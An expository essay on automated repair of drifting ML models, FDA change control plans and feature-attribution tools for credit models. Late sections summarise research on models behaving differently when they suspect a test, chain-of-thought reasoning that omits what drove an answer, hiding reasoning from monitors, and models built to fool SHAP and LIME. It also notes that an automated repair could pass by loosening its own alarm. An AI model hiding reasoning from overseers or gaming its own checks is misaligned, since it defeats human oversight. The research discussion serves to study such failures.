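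*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared nine ways of handling drift, including a cautious automatic loop that retrained only when it found something to repair. The loop had the lowest cost when the drift was harmless. When the drift did real damage, the loop reacted late and did too little, and the best methods changed only the model's decision threshold.

### From an alert to a tested repair

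The self-healing design has four stages. In the monitoring stage, software estimates the probability that the model has degraded.

The diagnosis stage assigns a probability to each cause on a finite list. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, the diagnosis for a model that predicts diabetes is 0.95 for poor data quality, 0.03 for concept drift (a changed relationship between inputs and outcome) and 0.02 for overfitting (learning quirks of the training data).

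In the adaptation stage, a policy turns these probabilities into candidate actions. For the diabetes model, one candidate is to delete impossible values, such as ages above 200, and retrain. The other is to add terms for the combined effects of several inputs. A conventional system would choose the same action whatever was wrong with the model.

Testing then estimates the error of the model after each action and selects the action with the lowest:

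a* = the action a that minimises E[loss of the model after a]

The expectation is taken over current data. The software adopts a repair only if it beats doing nothing, so a false alarm wastes little more than computing time, as long as the test is sound.

Rauba and colleagues built a version called H-LLM around GPT-4. It gives GPT-4 summary statistics from before and after the change, and the deployed model's accuracy in different ranges of each input. GPT-4 then lists possible causes, scores its confidence in them and proposes repairs. A full run takes 20 to 40 seconds.

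The software can carry out only some of the proposals, such as deleting a suspicious subset of the data or training a separate model for a subgroup. GPT-4 also suggested adding new inputs to account for seasonality, which the software often could not do. The bank in the default-rate example would also need new inputs if the share of self-employed applicants had risen.

### Confidence and correctness

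Rauba and colleagues measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy. For causes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

For the diabetes example:

H = −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.03 ln 0.03 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.049 + 0.105 + 0.078 ≈ 0.23

Entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Lower entropy means a more confident diagnosis. Entropy is 0 when the diagnosis puts all its probability on one cause, and reaches its maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, when it spreads the probability evenly over three causes.

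Low entropy does not mean the diagnosis is right. If the software had given a probability of 0.95 to overfitting and 0.02 to data quality, the entropy would still be 0.23. Measuring correctness requires knowing the true cause, as researchers do in a simulation. Rauba and colleagues measured it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When there is a single true cause, this equals −ln of the probability assigned to that cause, so lower is better.

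| Diagnosis | Entropy | Divergence if data quality is the cause | Divergence if overfitting is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 3.91 |
| Uniform guess | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A confident wrong diagnosis scores far worse than a highly uncertain one. A bank could compute the entropy as soon as it had a diagnosis, but the divergence only after someone had found the real cause.

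Rauba and colleagues also prove that the best possible diagnosis has zero entropy, meaning that it puts all the weight on one cause. They assume that the policy picks one cause at random, according to the diagnosis, and then picks an action for that cause. Suppose the actions for three causes leave the model with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The expected error is a weighted average of these, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the first cause. Putting all the weight on the third cause also gives zero entropy, but the expected error is then 30%, the worst possible result and higher than the 20% from a uniform guess. Assuming that the policy acts on a single cause also rules out hedging, such as choosing a repair that works tolerably under two plausible causes.

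H-LLM instructs GPT-4 to be right while reducing entropy, and its instructions include the sentence "Avoid being uncertain." This is worrying because a language model can comply by reporting higher probabilities without any more evidence.

The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the listed causes, so if the real cause is missing, its share goes to the others and the entropy may still be low. One published output shows how a list can leave out a plausible cause. When asked which of eight inputs was responsible for a drop in accuracy, GPT-4 rated its confidence in every one as extremely high, although the inputs had barely moved (the average age went from 49.7 to 49.9). It then gave each a probability of 12.5%. If the relationship between the inputs and diabetes had changed, one would expect steady inputs and lower accuracy everywhere, but that explanation wasn't an option because the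 list contained only inputs.

H-LLM is not limited to such a list, because it has other prompts for identifying broader causes. But it still depends on the statistics it receives and any context people supply. A table of averages would not show that a new broker had started sending the bank different applicants. A designer could add "something else" to the list, but the only sensible action for that diagnosis is to call a person.

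### The 2024 experiments

In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues simulated 100,000 patients before and 100,000 after a change in the relationship between eight health measurements and diabetes. They also corrupted some of the measurements. The table gives the model's accuracy after the change, with three of the eight measurements corrupted.

| Share of values corrupted | No retraining | New model on recent data | H-LLM |
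|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 77% | 95% |
| 5% | 44% | 69% | 90% |
| 20% | 46% | 61% | 70% |
| 50% | 49% | 51% | 52% |

H-LLM's advantage was large when a few values were wrong but almost disappeared when half of them were. In every case the best repair was to remove corrupted data and retrain. For example, the published filters remove patients aged over 187 and those with a blood pressure above 452. None of the rival methods in the table cleaned the data first, so the experiment largely compares retraining on cleaned data with retraining on dirty data. An ordinary rule against impossible values, which many banks already have, might have produced much of the gain.

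The team then took five public datasets on flight delays, poker hands, weather, electricity prices and forest types, and multiplied some inputs by a constant. H-LLM detected and reversed the distortion. In one set of runs, accuracy rose from 48% to 70% on poker hands but only from 53% to 56% on flight delays. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes the evaluation as covering healthcare and finance, but none of the datasets was financial.

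Rauba and colleagues also tested the system with one stage removed at a time. The full system reached 76% accuracy, compared with 62% without testing and 52% without diagnosis, which was no better than having no self-healing. Diagnosis seems to be the most valuable stage, but this comparison may overstate its value because GPT-4 proposed actions that made no sense without it. A fairer comparison would have given the testing stage a standard set of repairs, including data cleaning, without a diagnosis. On the same task, one conventional method for adapting to changing data reached 70% without diagnosis.

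Testing has clearer support. Without it, H-LLM simply installed GPT-4's favourite repair, and accuracy fell by 14 points.

### Newer systems

GPT-4 is now an old model, so its diagnoses are weak evidence of what current models could do. The tests from 2026 are also limited evidence, because they have mostly used small or cheap models.

*KC-Agent* (Bravo-Rocca, Guitart and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair agent built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The agent first tries a quick fix based on repairs that worked before. If accuracy on the new data rises by less than five percentage points, it makes small changes one at a time and keeps only those that raise the score. Across five datasets, including synthetic loan defaults, this second step raised the agent's average only from 75.4%, with quick fixes alone, to 76.8%. The quick fixes were mainly simple retraining or adding the new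 data to the old.

Bravo-Rocca and colleagues also prove that their agent never makes a model worse. The proof relies on the agent discarding any change that doesn't raise the score, so the guarantee covers only the data used to compute that score.

*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether knowing the cause helps. Its software monitors a stream of images and uses Qwen3.6-Flash to diagnose whether an apparent change comes from new categories, a new visual style or corrupted images, or is a false alarm. Each diagnosis has its own response. After corruption, for instance, the learning system keeps fewer of the new images in memory. Matching the response to the cause raised average accuracy over the stream from 80.5% to 82.1%, but final accuracy only from 82.1% to 82.2%. These gains may be optimistic, because the paper calls the adapted version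 an "oracle", which normally means that the researchers supplied the true cause. The paper does not report how often Qwen's diagnosis was right.

*AIVV* (2026) describes a loop for autonomous systems that tries each repair on a temporary copy of the model. One language model chooses between recalibration and further training, another applies the choice to the copy, and the deployed model stays unchanged if the copy fails its test. The copy is a good safeguard, but a repair could pass the test by making the system's error alarm less sensitive. The alarm goes off when an error exceeds a statistical limit, recalibration can change that limit, and the software tests the copy against the new limit.

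Commercial products are more cautious about installing fixes. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them using the vendors' documentation. An agent from the data company Databricks, then in preview, traces a failure through connected data, tests a fix on cloned data and applies it once a user approves. The most autonomous products worked within a single vendor's platform, where the software has access to the data, the schedules and the history of changes. Many failures have causes outside that platform. If a credit bureau changes its file format, an agent inside the bank's platform might detect the resulting blank fields but would have no record of the bureau's decision.

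The strongest production evidence comes from YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed changes to the recommendation model, wrote the code, trained new versions and tested them on live traffic. Engineers supplied the initial research idea and reviewed the final results. The agents ran on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten under the manual process. The average gain in YouTube's main metric from their successful changes was larger than the gain from 64% of the launches on the same part of the site over the previous six months.

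The agents, however, were looking for ways to improve a YouTube model that already worked, so they did not have to explain a failure. Their success shows that software can handle most of the work between an idea and a tested change in a large commercial system, if the company can measure the result within days or weeks.

### When the outcomes arrive late

H-LLM tests repairs on data that accumulate between a sudden change and its detection. This requires labels for those data, which lenders usually don't have yet. If a bank counts defaults within 12 months, it won't have complete results for January's loans until the following January. H-LLM's monitoring stage also needs labels, because its alarm depends on the model's errors. A lender that relied on it might learn about a problem a year late and then need another year to find out whether the repair had worked.

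Using the outcomes available so far can be worse than waiting for the rest. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans and the model predicts that 4% will default within a year, but the true figure is 6%, spread evenly over the year. After three months, 15 borrowers have defaulted. If software counts every other loan as good, it calculates a default rate of 1.5%, which makes the 4% prediction look too high. An automatic recalibration would lower predictions that were already too low. If the software instead counts only loans with a final outcome, and nobody has repaid early, it calculates a default rate of 100%.

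The right comparison for the 15 defaults is the 10 expected after three months. If that expectation were correct, 15 or more defaults would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The result is some evidence that the default rate is higher than expected, but it is too weak to justify much.

Research on retraining mostly avoids this difficulty. Dasari used about 1.35 million LendingClub loans whose final outcomes were known and revealed each outcome immediately after the prediction. This is a reasonable way to compare retraining rules, but no lender could have used the best-performing rule at the time, because it would not yet have known the outcomes.

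*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) did include labels that arrive late. Its software learned when to update a model that predicts flight delays, and did not update it when labels were missing. The software updated the model in fewer than 2% of periods, compared with about 10% for a fixed schedule. The model also had a somewhat higher F1 score, which combines the share of delays it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Performance held up when labels arrived ten batches late. But the model was barely better than chance under every update policy, and ten batches is a short delay in a stream of about 600.

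In the same study, Valli V and Ji's software made about 169 updates when they rewarded it for improving accuracy. It made about eight when they rewarded it for improving F1, and achieved a better F1 score. Fewer than a fifth of the flights were late, so accuracy mostly reflected the easy cases, the flights that were on time. Loan defaults are rarer still, so the choice of measure matters there too, and someone has to make it before the software can optimise anything.

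Rauba and colleagues suggest testing repairs on the most recent labeled data. In lending, those are loans from a year ago, which may predate the change. They also mention synthetic data and corrected historical data, but say both need more validation.

YouTube uses a fast loop to rank candidate changes on measures that are available immediately, and a slower loop to check the best ones against the results the company cares about. Both loops share a record of past experiments, so the agents can avoid changes that looked good on the fast measures and then failed. A bank could similarly use missed payments in the first three months as an early sign of default. But it would have far fewer chances to check that sign against actual defaults, and each check would take place under different economic conditions. It would also never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

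How quickly a bank can detect a problem depends on the cause. A data feed full of missing values or a rise in self-employed applicants shows up in the inputs the same day. If the same kinds of applicants have become riskier, the inputs may look normal, and the bank has to wait for defaults or rely on outside evidence. Automatic repair is therefore most plausible for data faults and least plausible for changes in borrowers' behaviour.

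### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that a model that keeps learning could diverge from the version the agency reviewed. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified future changes along with the device itself, so the agency doesn't have to review each change as it is made.

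The FDA proposed the approach in a 2019 discussion paper, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. It issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) summarised at the time, and the current version in August 2025. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts:

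- The description of modifications lists the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, validate and implement them. It includes acceptance criteria set in advance, as the surgeons' society SAGES notes in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

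If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new marketing submission for each.

Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring, went through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The developers put each patient's data in only one dataset, so the model could not score well by recognising patients from its training. They also compared the two versions within subgroups to confirm that the new one was not worse by more than a fixed margin (non-inferiority). These checks resemble EvalRx's acceptance gate, except that a regulator reviewed the rules beforehand.

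Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The guidance came out in December of that year, so uptake may have risen since.

The plans still rely on expert judgement. Experts at the company and the FDA decide in advance which changes are acceptable, which data to test them on and how much deterioration in a subgroup is too much. Applying those rules later may be routine. The plans save the most work when a manufacturer expects to make the same kind of change many times, such as retraining on scans from new hospitals.

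A plan can't cover changes that nobody anticipated. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission. Permission to retrain a model also doesn't mean that retraining is the right response to a particular failure.

A bank could write a similar plan for its credit model. The plan might allow recalibration once 2,000 loans have complete outcomes, but only after software has counted the blanks in the bureau's feed and compared default rates by type of borrower. Those checks would catch two of the causes that a simple recalibration hides, but only because a validator had thought of both beforehand. If the cause was a fraud ring using stolen identities, the feed could be complete and the mix of borrowers unchanged, and the plan would let the software raise everyone's predicted risk.

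## Using explanation tools to decide how to fix a credit model

If a credit model starts to predict too few defaults, a validator will want to know which inputs its predictions depend on. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability, so the validator can read the weights. A machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs has no single fixed weight for each input, so lenders use feature attribution to estimate how much each one contributes to the predictions. Many then treat the estimates as a prescription, and drop or modify the inputs that seem to contribute most to a problem.

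FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, tested this practice with economists from Stanford. Blattner, Stark and colleagues reported the first results in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), and the full results in a white paper with the same title (2023). Some of the tools described the credit models well, but removing the inputs they identified did not make the models fairer. Software that searched over whole models, without explaining any of them, did much better.

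### How feature attribution works

The best-known method is SHAP, which adapts a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model has two inputs, missed payments and card utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use). Its average prediction is a 5% chance of default, but for one applicant it predicts 15%. SHAP divides the extra 10 percentage points between the two inputs.

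It does so by hiding inputs and filling the gaps with values from other applicants. If it keeps only this applicant's missed payments, the prediction averages 9%. If it keeps only the utilisation, the prediction averages 7%. Each input's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

missed payments: ½ × [(9 − 5) + (15 − 7)] = 6 points

utilisation: ½ × [(7 − 5) + (15 − 9)] = 4 points

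The shares always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Calculating them exactly requires every combination of inputs, which is impossible for a model with hundreds of inputs, so the software uses a sample of the combinations. Different sampling methods can give different shares for the same applicant.

LIME, another popular tool, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. Permutation importance shuffles one input among all the applicants and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Unlike SHAP and LIME, it requires knowing who defaulted.

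### The models and the measures

Blattner and colleagues used credit-bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They built a logistic regression with 44 inputs, an XGBoost model with 652, and two neural networks. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Some of the companies added their own models.

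Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added their own versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and they published the companies' results anonymously. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation.

The team measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The logistic regression scored 0.820 and the XGBoost model 0.871.

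The fairness analysis compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic White applicants, using each person's group as estimated from name and location. The adverse impact ratio is the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority group's. Suppose a lender approves 90 of 200 minority applicants (45%) and 480 of 800 majority applicants (60%). The ratio is 0.75, and lenders often aim for at least 0.8. This lender could reach 0.8 by approving six more minority applicants or by rejecting 30 more majority applicants, and the ratio would not show which it had done.

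The ratio also depends on the cut-off for approval. The standardised mean difference avoids this by using the predictions themselves. It is the gap between the two groups' average predicted risk, divided by the standard deviation of all the predictions. In the XGBoost model, the average prediction was 12 percentage points higher for minority applicants, a standardised difference of 0.57.

All the models had large disparities, with adverse impact ratios between 0.66 and 0.81 at cut-offs chosen to give approved applicants a predicted default rate of 5%. A lender would normally reduce such disparities before using a model, but here reducing them was part of the test.

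### Did the tools describe the models correctly?

Nobody knows the true explanation of a 652-input model, so the researchers could not check whether the tools' explanations were correct. They tested fidelity instead, which is a tool's ability to identify inputs that matter to the model's predictions. Each tool selected ten inputs as the main drivers of the disparity, and the researchers compared these with inputs chosen at random.

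In one fidelity test, they took an input that a tool had identified and equalised it between the groups. For bankruptcies, for example, they resampled the applicants until bankruptcies were equally common in both groups, then ran the unchanged model on the new sample. For the XGBoost model, equalising one identified input raised the adverse impact ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random input. Equalising the top three raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for three random inputs.

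Results varied widely by tool. Tools that combined SHAP with a measure of how strongly each input was related to race beat the random choice 98% of the time when one input was equalised. Three tools that ignored how much the model relied on each input beat the random choice only 19% of the time. Two of the three were versions of "leave one out", in which the analyst removes or alters one input at a time and recalculates the disparity. Lenders have long used that approach with logistic regressions.

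A second test edited only the ten named inputs, in the direction that should have helped minority applicants, and the results were much weaker. For the XGBoost model, about two-thirds of the responses reduced the standardised difference, but only 4% improved the adverse impact ratio. Resampling people with fewer bankruptcies also brings in people with fewer missed payments and lower debts, while editing the bankruptcy count leaves those other inputs unchanged. The named inputs therefore worked well as labels for groups of related inputs, but much less well as separate causes.

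The team also measured consistency, or how many of the same inputs the tools select. On the more complex models, the tools with the highest fidelity shared almost six of their ten inputs, while the worst shared fewer than one. When the researchers grouped similar inputs, such as different measures of late payment, the best tools shared about seven. Consistency is useful only among good tools, because two tools can select the same wrong inputs.

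### From a correct description to a fairer model

The third test was usability, meaning whether the information helped someone do the job. For fair lending, the job was to find a less discriminatory alternative. The companies suggested fixes, and the researchers tested the resulting models on applicants whose data had not been used to build them.

Two companies recommended dropping the inputs most closely related to the disparity and retraining the model. With XGBoost, one company's recommendation reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and the other's reduced accuracy without making the model any fairer. A third company recommended giving some applicants more weight in training, which changed almost nothing, perhaps because it used only four different weights.

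Three other methods searched automatically over whole models. The researchers built the first, which trained the model to reduce prediction errors and the standardised difference at the same time. Changing the relative weight of the two goals produced a range of models, from the most accurate to the fairest. The second added an adversary, a separate model that predicts an applicant's race from the credit model's output. Training continued until those predictions were inaccurate enough. The third tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using race, and left someone else to measure how fair the resulting models were.

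These searches typically raised the adverse impact ratio by about 0.10 and lowered the AUC by about 0.025. That drop in AUC means the fairer model would misorder about 25 more of every 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer.

The table shows the fairest model from each method when the lender approves everyone with a predicted risk below 20%. The approval rates are approximate, and the ratios are calculated from them.

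| XGBoost model | Minority approval rate | Majority approval rate | Adverse impact ratio | Rise in minority false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 56% | 78% | 0.72 | – |
| First method | 66% | 80% | 0.83 | 7 points |
| Second method | 67% | 78% | 0.86 | 8 points |
| Third method | 76% | 86% | 0.88 | 16 points |

False approvals, which are loans to people who later default, rose in every case. A loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. The last model also approved 8 percentage points more of the majority group, so part of its better ratio may come from looser lending. Any of the original models would have reached a ratio of 0.8 if the lender had raised its cut-off to somewhere between 30% and 40%.

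Dropping inputs failed even though the tools had identified them correctly. The fidelity test measured what would happen if the two groups of applicants were alike in some respect, but a lender can only change the model, and a retrained model uses other inputs that carry much of the same information. Without the count of payments 90 days late, for example, it will rely more on the count of payments 60 days late. The disparity remains, and the model predicts a little worse because the substitute is not quite as good. An automated search, by contrast, can adjust hundreds of inputs together and measure the disparity after each adjustment.

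A similar gap appeared when the team asked how a rejected applicant could qualify within a year. For the XGBoost model, the tools suggested an average of 62 changes per person, which would have won approval for only 36% of the applicants. One tool reached 98%, but it needed 235 changes per person. About a third of the applicants received advice that shared no inputs with the main reasons the same company had given for their rejection. The task was hard because many of these applicants were far from the cut-off. Still, as with the fairness results for a whole model, these results show that the reason for one person's outcome may be a poor guide to changing it.

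The successful searches did not depend on any list of causes, and one of the EvalRx repairs also worked without a supported diagnosis. This is good evidence that software can prescribe a fix without a diagnosis, as long as someone can measure the goal.

### How far the result goes

In the study, a mechanical rule that drops whatever the tool ranks highest failed. This isn't evidence against human judgement, which the study did not test. The credit bureau made the researchers hide the names of many inputs, so the companies' experts couldn't use what they knew about lending. An expert who sees that a model relies on two overlapping measures of debt might merge them, or replace income with the ratio of debt to income.

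Only two companies proposed that rule for the main models. On the logistic regression, dropping inputs did sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness. But the researchers replaced the dropped inputs because the model would otherwise have had too few, so some of the gain may come from the replacements.

The team applied the models to a second sample of new applicants, 28% of whom belonged to the minority group, up from about 20%. Accuracy and fairness both got worse, as expected, but the fairer models found by the automated searches kept most of their advantage over the originals. When the companies had to search again without data on race, reaching the same level of fairness lowered AUC by another 0.01 to 0.02. These results are from 2023, and newer methods may do better.

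No search method was best for every model and every measure. Blattner and colleagues suspect that each did best on the measure it was built to improve. One company's model looked much fairer by the adverse impact ratio at a 20% cut-off, but not by the standardised difference. A bank's automated acceptance gate would pass or fail this model depending on which measure someone had chosen.

The right measure depends on how the bank will use the model. If the bank has one product and a fixed cut-off, the approval ratio at that cut-off describes what applicants will experience. If it also uses the predictions to set interest rates, the measure should cover the whole range of predictions. Neither measure counts the people who will default on the extra loans. Someone has to decide how to weigh these defaults against the chosen measure before the search begins, and then choose one of the models it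 produces.

An explanation can still help with that choice. A lender may want to know whether the fairer model relies on an input that is little more than a proxy for race, or one that would embarrass the lender if customers learned of it. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the project's policy overview, also recommends checking whether the lost accuracy falls mainly on particular groups of borrowers. An average drop of 0.025 could hide a much larger one among people with short credit histories, for example.

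### Explaining why a model has got worse

The study's work on model risk management is closer to the problem validators usually face. The researchers used each tool to identify ten inputs that drove the model's predictions overall, then changed those inputs in the direction that should lower predicted risk. Of the 16 sets of inputs based on SHAP, 14 moved the predictions more than both random inputs and the closest correlated substitutes did. Both failures were on the XGBoost model, so SHAP, though popular, failed for two of the six tools that used it on that model.

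Then the team applied the 2012 models to applicants from 2010 and 2015 and asked which inputs explained the change. To check an answer, it resampled the 2012 applicants so that the ten named inputs matched those of the 2010 or 2015 applicants, then compared the effect with the actual change. In the table, 100% would mean the named inputs reproduced the whole change. The figures are averages for the XGBoost model and the larger neural network.

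| How the ten inputs were chosen | Change in average prediction | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values from the original data | 147% | 26% |
| Largest change in the inputs' distribution | 302% | 36% |
| Largest change in the inputs' importance | 89% | 71% |
| At random | 4% | 9% |

Every method did far better than chance. But the inputs whose distribution had changed most would alone have moved the average prediction three times as far as it actually moved, so other inputs must have moved it in the opposite direction. A validator who read only the list of ten would have expected a much bigger problem than the bank had.

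The 89% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same resampling made the overall distribution of predictions shift almost six times too far by another common measure. The real changes were also small, with the AUC of these models falling by only 0.014, so a modest error could produce a large percentage. Blattner and colleagues warn that even a figure close to 100% would not prove that the named inputs caused the change.

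They also built a small substitute model from the ten inputs and checked whether it deteriorated as much as the original. Substitutes built from random inputs reproduced between 65% and 87% of the deterioration, so this test is weak evidence of which tool is best.

SHAP is also limited when a model gets worse, because it is calculated from the inputs and the model's predictions, without the outcomes. In the earlier example of a bank that predicts 4% defaults and sees 6%, suppose the cause is the closure of a large employer. If the applicants' recorded inputs look the same as before, the unchanged model makes the same predictions and SHAP produces the same values, even though defaults have risen by half. If the cause is a faulty feed that turns missed payments into zeros, the contribution of missed payments will suddenly change, and SHAP could be quite useful. Permutation importance can react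 to either cause, but only once the bank knows who has defaulted.

### Why attributions mislead

Correlated inputs are the most common problem. A common version of SHAP fills in hidden inputs one at a time, as though they were unrelated. For example, an applicant might earn $50,000 and owe $20,000, so that debt is 40% of income. If the tool replaces the debt with another person's $60,000 but keeps the ratio at 40%, those two values imply an income of $150,000, even if the file still lists $50,000. The attribution then depends partly on how the model treats applicants who do not exist. A version designed for decision trees handles some of these relationships, but probably not all.

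People can exploit this weakness. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a model that discriminates against real people but shows no bias on the artificial cases that the tools create, so the tools attribute its decisions to harmless inputs. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to defend against such attacks. A bank's own developers may have no reason to cheat, but a validator reviewing an outside vendor's model can't assume the model is fair just because the attributions look harmless.

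Disagreement between tools is less worrying but much more common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% of them met conflicting explanations in their daily work. Some disagreement is harmless, as when one tool ranks payments 60 days late first and another ranks payments 90 days late first. That difference matters more if an automatic rule drops the top-ranked input, because the two tools would then produce different models.

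*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), a paper with authors from Arthur, proposes training models so that explanation tools disagree less about them. This could make a validator's work easier, but explanations that agree can still be wrong. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a family of explanation methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary tasks, such as predicting what the model will do if an input changes slightly.

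The theorems concern methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, as the 6 and 4 points did above. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. The models must also come from a moderately rich class, which roughly means that their outputs can change for some inputs without having to change for all the others. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

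A model with a single input is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the input is the number of recent credit applications, and equal numbers of people have made zero, one, two, three or four. Here are the default risks that two models predict:

| Recent applications | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| Model B | 1% | 3% | 9% | 8% | 4% | 5% |

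Models A and B both predict a risk of 8% for someone with three applications. The average prediction is 5% and there is only one input, so a complete attribution method must assign that input 3 percentage points in both cases. With two applications, the predicted risk would fall to 5% under model A but rise to 9% under model B. Because the attribution is the same for both models, it can't be used to determine whether two applications would have been better for this person.

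The same thing can happen to each input when a model has many. If the model adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's SHAP value is its effect minus the average of that effect. This again leaves out whether the effect is rising or falling at that point.

The theorems are compatible with SHAP working on some models. Logistic regression can't produce model B, because each input pushes the risk in only one direction. A lender can impose the same restriction on XGBoost, and one company in the FinRegLab study did so for most of its inputs. Real models may also be smoother than the worst cases in a proof. But a validator can't tell from the attribution alone whether SHAP fails on a particular model.

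### Testing an explanation against a task

An easy way to answer the applicant's question is to run the model on two applications and compare the results. Bilodeau and colleagues make the more general point that once someone has defined the task, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than a complicated attribution method.

This is also the best defence of attribution. A tool that can't explain everything may still be reliable for one job, and a bank can test whether it is. The FinRegLab researchers ran such a test without knowing the true explanations, by comparing the inputs each tool picked with random inputs and with closely correlated ones. Any bank could repeat that comparison on its own model, and it should not use a tool to choose repairs if the tool does no better than random choice.

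A bank can test the tool even better by creating the fault itself. It could blank out the missed payments in a tenth of last year's applications and see whether the tool identifies missed payments as the problem. Repeating this with other inputs and faults would give the tool's error rate for each kind of fault. If the tool finds 95% of broken feeds, software might safely use it to alert the data team, or even to stop the feed. But that result wouldn't measure how well the tool detects a change in borrowers' behaviour.

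Researchers who study how language models work internally have moved in a similar direction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues for judging this work by measurable results on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. One of his examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have been behaving well only for that reason. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more. They learned something important about the model without fully understanding how it worked.

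### When the model explains itself

A language model can also supply an explanation in words, which is more convenient and easier to believe than a list of 652 numbers. Systems such as H-LLM, the GPT-4 repair software described earlier, use such explanations to choose a repair. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so readers naturally take that reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer.

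A model's written reasoning is often an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old, and the rates for newer ones may be quite different, but the experiment shows that sensible reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

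Written reasoning seems to be more informative when the task is hard. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that merely justifies an answer from reasoning that the model needs in order to reach it. If a model has to write out several steps to solve a problem, it can't easily omit them and still get the right result. In the paper's experiments, models needed a lot of help to hide such steps from a monitor. This suggests that a bank has more reason to trust the written steps of a long calculation than the two sentences that accompany a quick judgement about an applicant.

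A model's account of its actions can also be wrong, as it sometimes was in Huyut's simulated bank, but a bank can check it against its records. The model's reasons are harder to check because no database stores them.

The experiment with hints suggests a practical test. Suppose a language model reads loan files and flags one for review, giving a short credit history as the reason. The bank can run the file again with a longer history, and then with the original history and a different postcode. If the flag stays when the history changes but disappears when the postcode changes, it depended on the postcode rather than the stated reason. The bank would need to run each version several times, because the model may give different answers to the same file. This is the same approach as running the credit model with two applications instead of three.

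Another possibility is to look inside the model. In December 2025, Anthropic described "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions in plain language about their own activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a text). The answers could reveal a consideration that the written reasoning omits. But a language model also generates these answers, so they need testing as much as the reasoning does.

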